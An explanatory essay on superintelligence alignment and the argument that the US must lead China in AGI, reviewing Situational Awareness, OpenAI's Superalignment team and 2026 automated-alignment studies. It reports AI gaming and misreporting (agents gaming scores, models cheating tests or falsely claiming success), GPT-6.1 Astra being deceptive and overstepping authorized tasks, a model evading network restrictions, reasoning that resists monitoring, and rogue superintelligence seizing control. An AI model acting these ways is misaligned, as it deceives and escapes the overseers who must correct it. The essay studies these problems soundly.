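# Superintelligence alignment as a condition for winning an AGI race with China

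## What alignment meant before the race argument

Superintelligence alignment is the problem of ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people reliably do what their developers intend. Until 2024, the best-known public statements about it treated the danger as common to all countries, since a system that escaped human control would threaten everyone. That year, several American authors tied the problem to the national aim of reaching superintelligence before China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program for artificial general intelligence, but its recommendation does not mention alignment. The authors who do mention alignment disagree about whether it is a means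 of winning the race or a goal that winning would serve.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive work. OpenAI's Charter sets a lower bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because once AI systems do AI research, progress from human-level to superhuman AI could become very rapid. They call this an intelligence explosion, and if it happens, people will have little time to learn how to control the resulting systems.

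Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions those are, and everyday usage is looser still. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) describes alignment as AI programs sharing the goals of the people who use them, while OpenAI wrote in 2023 of systems that "follow human intent". Developers, users and humanity at large are different parties. A system that faithfully carried out one government's orders would count as aligned with that government, even if everyone else objected, and engineers in Beijing could build such a system as well as engineers in San Francisco could. Loss of control, by contrast, means that humans, including the developers, can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, so the developers lose along with everyone else.

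Superalignment is the alignment of systems too capable for humans to check their work directly. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they judge to be good. This works as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a future system writes millions of lines of software to run a national power grid. Engineers can see that the lights stay on, but they cannot read and follow the whole program, so they will approve a version with a hidden fault that shows only in a rare emergency as readily as they approve a sound one. A system that learns from their approval learns to write software that engineers approve of, which is close to what they wanted but may differ from it in the cases where a fault is dangerous.

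### Four statements of a shared risk

OpenAI's 2018 Charter states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and expresses concern that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as helping others to advance safety "instead of racing with them".

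So all of humanity is at risk, and the developers of AGI, OpenAI first among them, have to act. The wording does not limit the promise to American projects. But OpenAI does not say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, so someone who thinks no project under the Chinese Communist Party could ever qualify can accept the clause and still want to race. OpenAI also argues in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI's effect on society. Later authors apply a version of this argument to nations.

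The clause was still on the company's website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, does not repeat the promise. Altman does expect that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious alignment problems before going further.

The second document is a one-sentence statement, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023). Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and AI professors from Chinese universities.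 No leader from Meta signed. The statement concerns a risk to all of humanity, but it doesn't specify who should act, and signing it committed the company heads to nothing. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the task would require "global action" and pointed to the world's record of cooperation on nuclear risks. The press release also mentions that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later called for international coordination. Eighteen months after the statement, the congressional commission took the bomb program as its model.

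Five weeks after the statement, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It admitted that it had no way to steer such a system, since humans would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to solve the core technical problems within four years, by mid-2027. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at great scale. *Situational Awareness* later adopted this approach.

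OpenAI's standard for a solution included evidence that would convince the wider community of machine learning and safety researchers. The company also meant to share its results broadly, and it considered the safety of other companies' models part of its job. Here too, the danger is to humanity. The announcement mentions OpenAI's research team, the outside experts it hoped to recruit, and "new institutions for governance", which it does not describe, but not China or the United States.

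Governments took up the same vocabulary that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants wrote that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They called many AI risks "inherently international in nature", and so best handled through international cooperation. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, backed the text (UK Government, 2023). It states that nations, international bodies, companies, civil society and universities should all act, and that developers of the most capable systems have a "particularly strong responsibility".

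China's presence makes this the most important of the four for what came later. The governments agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They did not agree to limit or delay anything. The declaration is decent evidence that Beijing and Washington could both endorse a description of loss of control as a shared risk, but it doesn't show whether either would give up an advantage because of it.

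### OpenAI, China and the end of the Superalignment team

Talk of an AI race with China predates 2024. The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some OpenAI employees worried about Chinese theft before the company had a Superalignment team. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, describes how a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. Executives told the staff in April 2023. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known tie to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. Some employees nonetheless feared that China could do the same and that stolen AI might one day endanger American national security. In July 2023, OpenAI announced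 its plan to protect humanity from superintelligence.

Goldman (2025) traces Aschenbrenner's career in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*. He came from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. He co-founded the university's chapter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has greatly influenced AI safety research. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity that gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, and he was the only member besides its two leaders whom the company named in the announcement.

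OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed source. Aschenbrenner gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, which Transformer described in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key algorithmic secrets. A few weeks later, he said, the company had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to some board members. HR gave him a formal warning and, according to Futurism, he said that HR called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive".

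OpenAI dismissed him several months later. The immediate trigger was a document on preparedness and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said that such sharing was normal at the company and that he had removed anything sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that a company lawyer had asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a second warning.

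OpenAI says it fired him for leaking internal information. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. CryptoSlate, relaying the same reporting, adds that OpenAI says it dealt with the hack and informed its board before he joined. That seems to conflict with his chronology, in which the incident came after the memo. Perhaps he meant a different incident, or one side has the order wrong. Both sides accept that he raised the security concerns, and he admits sharing the document. They disagree about why he was fired, and each has reason to favor its own version.

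The memo's content is more relevant to the race argument than the reason for the firing. People who fear a runaway AI and people who fear China both want models secured against theft. A thief who copies a model can run it without the safeguards its makers planned, and also wipes out their lead. A researcher could move from the first fear to the second without changing his practical advice.

The team lasted about a month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" immediately afterwards (Fortune, 2024). That Friday Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled for computing power. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. According to Axios, OpenAI said publicly that it was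 integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, a change already under way for some weeks. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and they emphasized testing the models then in development.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received anything close to that share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. All six spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike's complaint, made under his own name, supports their account. One of the six said that nobody had ever told the team how the 20% would be calculated. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most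 of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, though keeping it would have required other people to use the chips.

Leike said alignment research was short of resources because the company put products first, and neither he nor Kahn's sources gave China as the reason. The first large program for aligning superintelligence therefore ran into trouble over ordinary commercial priorities before anyone invoked a national emergency.

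Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* two months after his dismissal. Goldman notes that AI researchers already used the phrase for the safety risk that a model becomes aware of its own circumstances. Aschenbrenner applied it to governments and investors, who in his view needed to understand how soon AGI might come and what the United States stood to lose by falling behind. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a conversation with Patel, he called superintelligence "absolutely decisive for national power". He launched a hedge fund based on the same forecast at the same time, so he stood to gain financially if people believed him, though that does not make the forecast wrong. According to Goldman, many safety researchers felt betrayed, while others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad to see them reach a larger public.

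OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, has since put the national view beside the universal one. It describes AI development through three "overlapping lenses": commercial, national and human. The national and human lenses overlap as long as a country's interest in having the most capable systems and everyone's interest in controllable ones lead to the same decisions. They may not overlap when a government has to choose between another month of safety work and another month of lead, and it would then be unclear what alignment is for and whom it should serve.

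## Situational Awareness on controlling systems smarter than their makers

Aschenbrenner gives the technical half of his argument in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He is worried about how people will control AI systems smarter than they are. He thinks the problem is solvable, but nobody has solved it yet, and he expects the attempt to be "incredibly tense" if there is an intelligence explosion.

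### Control first, values separately

Aschenbrenner uses "alignment" to mean the ability to control, steer and trust an AI system. In practice, he wants developers to be able to add "side constraints", such as not lying, obeying the law and not copying itself out of its data center. In his example, a model learns by trial and error to run a business and make money. Training reinforces whatever makes money, which sometimes includes fraud and hacking, so the model may learn both unless somebody notices and penalizes it. He claims that developers have no reliable way to prevent this in a system much smarter than they are, but not that it will happen.

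Aschenbrenner treats the choice of which values to give the system as a separate question. He grants that people can misuse alignment techniques, but argues that anyone who wants a law-abiding AI first needs a way to make it obey any law. That seems right, and it makes his kind of alignment easy for a national program to adopt. A government can want control over its AI systems without settling ethical questions, and it will want control over weapons at least as much as over chatbots. Aschenbrenner expects armed forces to depend on these systems within a few years, because a country that kept them out would be at the mercy of one that didn't. If he is right, a country that won the race with a system it could not control would have given that system control of its military.

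Aschenbrenner says that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers nobody has thought of yet, and says superintelligence might let authoritarians stay in power for billions of years. He has also argued strongly against a pause in AI development. Someone who ranks the dangers this way has a reason to accept some risk of losing control of superintelligence to avoid losing the race to a dictatorship, but his critics rank them differently.

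### Why human feedback stops working

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training an AI on human ratings works only if the raters can judge its output. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. A rater can't tell whether the code contains a hidden way in for attackers, so her rating is no use for training. He saw early signs of this problem in 2024. AI companies were already paying professional software engineers to rate code, and pay for labeling work had risen from a few dollars to around $100 an hour for the hardest questions. Hiring better raters will stop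 helping once even the world's best experts can't judge the output.

Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion might take less than a year. He doubts that engineers would have time to fix alignment methods the way they fix most things, by waiting for a small failure and then repairing the fault. During the explosion, human feedback would go from working well to not working at all. The consequences of a failure would grow from a chatbot using bad language to an escaped system breaking into military networks, so the first serious failure anyone notices might already be a catastrophe.

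The systems would also become stranger, because automated researchers would fit a decade or more of progress into the same months. The final models might differ in both architecture and training methods from the models that people had studied. In Aschenbrenner's account, the race with China makes all of this worse, mainly by adding pressure to go ahead before anyone understands the system. He imagines a company that has ambiguous test results, automated researchers reporting that all is well, and news that China has just stolen its model.

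### The plan for muddling through

Situational Awareness proposes that people first align systems that are only somewhat superhuman, then use those systems to do the research needed to align their successors.

Aligning human-level systems would not be enough for the first stage, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a system matches a human researcher at the researcher's weakest skill, it will be far better at other things, such as writing code. Aschenbrenner compares supervising such a system to a smart high school student supervising someone with a PhD, and supervising true superintelligence to a first grader doing the same.

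Aschenbrenner proposes several methods for the first stage and expects none of them to suffice alone. One is to have experts evaluate the system's work, since judging work is easier than doing it. A paper can take months to write but only a couple of hours to assess, so experts will catch a good deal of misbehavior even in a system somewhat smarter than they are. Another is scalable oversight, which gives the human an AI assistant. Nobody can carefully read a million lines of code, but a person can check line 394,894 if a second model has flagged it as suspicious. He expects this to help when there is too much output for a person to review. He is less hopeful about ideas the supervisor can't understand, such as quantum mechanics for someone who knows only Newton's physics.

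For questions that people can't check, Aschenbrenner relies on generalization. Developers would train a model to be honest on questions that people can check, in the hope that it stays honest on the rest. He points out that models trained to behave well with English examples also tend to behave well in French. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would help developers verify that the honesty carried over. He regards a complete account of a large model's workings as a moonshot and prefers partial tools, such as a lie detector based on the model's internal signals. He also wants to read the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer, and thinks some fairly simple measures could keep this text readable and honest for longer.

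The last method is testing. Researchers would plant faults in a model to see whether safety training removes them, and early work suggested that some faults survive. Developers also need measurements good enough to judge whether the next increase in capability is safe. Aschenbrenner says the science of such measurements is in its infancy, which is a large gap because the plan depends on knowing when to stop.

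In the second stage, millions of automated researchers, each smarter than the best human ones, would work on aligning the next generation. Aschenbrenner argues that companies should be willing to give this work a large share of their computing power, and should have very high confidence in their methods before each further tenfold increase in scale. He also wants further layers of defense, so that an alignment failure need not be catastrophic. He acknowledges that people would be relying on the word of automated researchers whose honesty is itself in question. He also asks whether alignment research would keep up with capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure.

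### An experiment with a weak supervisor

Aschenbrenner had helped to test the idea of generalization at OpenAI. No superhuman model existed for people to supervise, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see the best it could do.

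Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the student is the large model trained on flawed labels, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor, errors included, would recover none of it.

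On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. Students did worse on chess puzzles. They recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, and larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. The third task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. This is what a reward model does, so the task was the closest of the three to real alignment training. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on it.

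The team also tried a staged approach like the one in Aschenbrenner's plan, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. This helped in chess, helped a little with language tasks in early trials, and did not help with predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues also caution that their large models were trained on human-written text that already included human-level answers, whereas nobody can supply superhuman answers to train a superhuman model. They add that future models will have learned a great deal about how people judge things, and may learn to give the answers a human rater would give, including the mistaken ones.

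The team found the results encouraging but concluded that human feedback in its simple form would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Aschenbrenner fairly summarizes the results as showing that generalization solves part of the problem but certainly not all of it. The experiment supports his account of the problem more than his confidence in a solution.

### AI systems as alignment researchers in 2026

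In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had given the same problem to AI agents. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how two Anthropic researchers spent a week on the task with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a common forum, then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, has five authors, two of whom, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the 2023 experiment.

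The 97% result has caveats. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics, which they had not worked on, but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method, so the trial is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale, but it gives no evidence that the approach works. Some agents also gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct and told the large model to pick that, ignoring the supervisor. Anthropic caught these entries and disqualified them.

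A second study, in August, covered a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The gains also appeared on tests the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

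The agents' lead over people is less impressive than the averages suggest. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The 28 people in the study had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. They also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

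Another trial comes close to the second stage of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a weaker system aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. That is a remarkable result for so little training. But the supervisor was barely weaker than the student, scoring 156 to its 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. The 65% also comes from the same audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

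On Anthropic's blog, the report has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" describes the failures better, because researchers could already measure all ten. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, automated researchers would have to deal with failures that nobody has a test for.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this difference could be fatal. It warns that the plan could end in a convincing but wrong assurance that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the automated researchers is scheming. Developers can't safely test whether a very capable system would turn on them by letting it try, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and people are not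 good at judging how much that evidence shows.

They also have to judge the combined evidence. Suppose automated researchers produce 200 studies that all find a new model honest. If every study relies on the same mistaken idea of how a dishonest model would behave, together they provide little more evidence than one would. A shared mistake is more likely when copies of one AI system wrote all the studies. Training those systems on human approval worsens the problem by removing the errors that reviewers notice and leaving the ones they miss.

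In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but here a developer may release the next system before anyone finds them. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already misreport their work. By the developers' figures, when a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29% of cases. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The argument is about errors they can't catch, and the Anthropic studies don't answer it because they used problems chosen for their clear scores.

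### The two Astra models

Aschenbrenner hoped that the first AGIs would think in readable text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor on the company's own tests. It also reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, which makes one of the main ways of checking the model's behavior less dependable.

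Astra's design has added to the worry. An ordinary reasoning model writes down its steps and reads them back as it goes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that part of Astra runs its calculations through the same layers several times without writing anything between passes. This saves computing power, but people cannot read what happens in those passes. Aschenbrenner had predicted that efficiency would lead to a change of this kind, though he expected it towards the end of an intelligence explosion.

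OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, so the new design may not explain OpenAI's finding. Several experts in Kahn's report worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the design and taking it further. Kahn adds that unwritten reasoning is harder for rivals to imitate, at a time when American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs. He doesn't suggest that this was OpenAI's motive, but a company that wants to protect its lead over China has a reason to choose such designs, even though they leave its own safety staff with less reasoning to read.

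At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. It was also less likely to give up on difficult work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorized limits. This resembles Aschenbrenner's example of the model that learns to make money, because training rewards a model for finishing the job and crossing a boundary is sometimes a way to finish it.

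In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that no AI company had shown much willingness to make costly trade-offs for safety. The shelving by OpenAI, his former employer, is evidence against that. He also doubted that a company would notice if a model escaped. When a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September, the company's monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, according to Mint, though the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

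OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is better than Aschenbrenner feared, but well short of what his plan requires. OpenAI held back a product, but it will go on refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The tests also gave a clear warning, and the decision would be much harder with a model that passed its tests for reasons nobody understood. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not be making such decisions. Aschenbrenner would presumably have some sympathy with that objection, since he wants people to take the decision to build each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as a military operation.

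### Whether the problem is tractable

Some of the strongest critics of this chapter in June 2024 agreed with much of the rest of Situational Awareness. They too expected superintelligence soon and thought AI companies were not taking the danger seriously, but they thought Aschenbrenner was far too optimistic about control. His plan requires a young field to make major breakthroughs within a few years or even months, some of them on problems nobody has identified yet. A government bureaucracy then has to recognize the right answers and act on them without a serious mistake. He concedes part of this in a note, where he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" that might be the only one available. The critics reply that governments could also forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

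The objection predates the essay. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the company's 2023 announcement, welcomed the money and effort but questioned whether using AI to align AI made the hard parts any easier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling superintelligence, has since written in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

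Their main technical argument is that researchers can test a control method only on systems too weak to overpower them, but the method then has to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. The two cases will differ in many ways at once, and if the method fails on the stronger system, nobody will be able to repair it. Raising capabilities slowly doesn't remove this step, although it gives people longer to prepare.

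The best reply is that there is such a step, but failure is not likely. Every test differs from real use in some way, yet engineers still learn a lot about cars on the road from crash tests. The pessimist has to say which difference will matter, and a good candidate is that a system might behave well only as long as people can correct it. But researchers can look for that specifically, and capable AI systems may help them. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating AI, including scalable oversight and the detection of scheming. People's ability to check AI research would then improve as AI systems got better at doing it.

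This reply is strong if human-level AI researchers exist for several years before anything far more capable does. Aschenbrenner expects that period to last perhaps less than a year, so the reply helps him less than it would help someone with a slower forecast. The 2026 studies support him on one point by showing that AI agents can do useful alignment research quickly and cheaply where a reliable score exists. They don't test the disputed step, because people could stop every system involved. Pessimists can fairly say that no such study ever will, but that also means their own estimate of near-certain failure rests more on argument than on experiment. Both sides agree that more time would help, and Aschenbrenner hopes to get it from an American lead over China.

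## Situational Awareness on China and the use of a lead

Aschenbrenner makes his political argument in two further chapters of *Situational Awareness*, one about China and the other, "IV. The Project", about the government program he expects. He wants to show how the United States could get the time to align a superintelligent system without letting China win. He says little in these chapters about how to align it.

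### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, and he repeats some of them in both chapters, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive advantage, meaning superiority large enough to defeat any rival, including its nuclear deterrent.
2. China can compete, by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models.
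3. If the two countries are close together, each will drop its precautions for fear that the other will get there first.
4. They can't rely on a treaty to slow down, because either side could gain too much by breaking it.
5. So the democracies will have time to align superintelligence only if they are well ahead and can give up part of their lead.
6. Only a government project can protect that lead and decide how to spend it.

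In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up. Its factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's chip gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He considered that tolerable because manufacturing the chips accounts for a small part of a data center's cost. He was more worried about China's advantage in electricity. The largest training cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

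He expects American companies to have better algorithms, perhaps worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thinks a spy could pass on the essentials in "a one-hour call", and that Chinese engineers already have the practical skill to use them. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, would be even worse. With a copy of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, finish first. China's present priorities may differ from what it could do, since Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world.

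Some researchers agree that a close race makes people careless but draw other conclusions from it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners and that the consequences will grow as their systems become more capable. He wants common safety standards and ways to verify them. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a long period of uncertainty about who has what is more dangerous than speed, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. But she is concerned with miscalculation between governments, and a race that avoids it could still leave too little time for alignment.

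Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He compares it with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which worked because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built fifty more would have gained little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the same fifty would have let that country dominate everyone. He thinks a halt to superintelligence would be like disarming completely, because a country that secretly resumed work could be unbeatable within months. His pessimism therefore depends on his belief that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If cheating gave only a modest edge, an agreement on AI would be more like 1980s arms control.

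### Alignment for victory, or victory for alignment

People who make the race argument often conflate two claims. The first is that America needs alignment to win, because a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control has lost, whatever happens to its rival. The second is that America needs a lead to achieve alignment, because only a country well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

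Winning the race may require alignment, and alignment may require a lead. These claims can both be true, but they support different advice about the years before superintelligence arrives. The first implies that alignment work can't be postponed and that no lead is large enough to replace it. Under the second, a government can put speed first and promise to do the safety work later, once its lead gives it time.

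The chapter on China is mostly about the second claim. Situational Awareness argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" and calls a healthy lead by an alliance of democracies "the main—perhaps the only—hope we have". Aschenbrenner wants to be able to "cash in" part of the lead, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get better evidence of safety, or by giving a large share of the available computing power to alignment research. He thinks this would be possible with a two-year lead, but that with only two months there would be "no margin at all for safety" and the United States would almost certainly race ahead at full speed.

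He assumes the first claim more than he argues for it. In his chapter on The Project, he lists among its tasks avoiding a "rogue superintelligence that tries to seize control from its human overseers". He also expects armed forces to depend on such systems, so a country that couldn't control its own could hardly be said to have won. But he doesn't say outright in either chapter that a misaligned superintelligence would leave no winner. He comes closest when he warns that a narrow win would be "a pyrrhic victory", though that warning is at least as much about new weapons and repeated military crises as about a system that escapes control.

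Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead for safety research, but the military value he places on a lead would make a government less willing to give any of it up. He writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". A president who believes this and is eight months ahead will find it very hard to use six of those months for safety research whose results are difficult to measure. The two-year lead Aschenbrenner describes would ease the problem, but he doesn't show that the United States is likely to have one.

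Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese victory also assumes that China solves alignment. He describes a dictator in firm control of superintelligence, whose robot soldiers and police are "programmed to be perfectly obedient", so that neither a coup nor a popular uprising could ever remove him. If alignment is as difficult as Aschenbrenner thinks, and China is as hurried as he fears, Beijing may well end up with a system that obeys nobody. Americans have reason to fear either result, but Chinese leaders also have reason to fear the second, which gives them a selfish motive for caution.

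In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to work through a version of this. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In his version, the United States and China get the most economic growth if they cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" makes matters worse. When he adds the accumulating risks of misalignment, misuse and proliferation, cooperation can become possible. The model can't establish how real leaders weigh these factors, but it shows that a treaty is less fanciful if they believe misalignment leaves no winner.

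Aschenbrenner anticipates part of this, saying that leaders who understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much they could gain by getting it first. That is probably right, so whether they would race depends on how likely they think they are to lose control. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable, so he gives more weight to the gains. Somebody who expected almost any rushed superintelligence to escape control would see little to gain from racing.

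### The Project

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he calls The Project. He says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", though he also calls The Project "the only sane" option. He expects it to start the way the US response to Covid did in March 2020, when officials who had dismissed the virus for weeks shut down the country and Congress approved trillions of dollars. He thinks a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery that Chinese spies have been inside American AI companies, could trigger a similar response.

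The leading companies would then "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their work, without the government needing to nationalize them. He imagines a joint venture between the AI companies, the large cloud computing companies and the government, in which the companies would work with the government somewhat as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. Congress would pay for the chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

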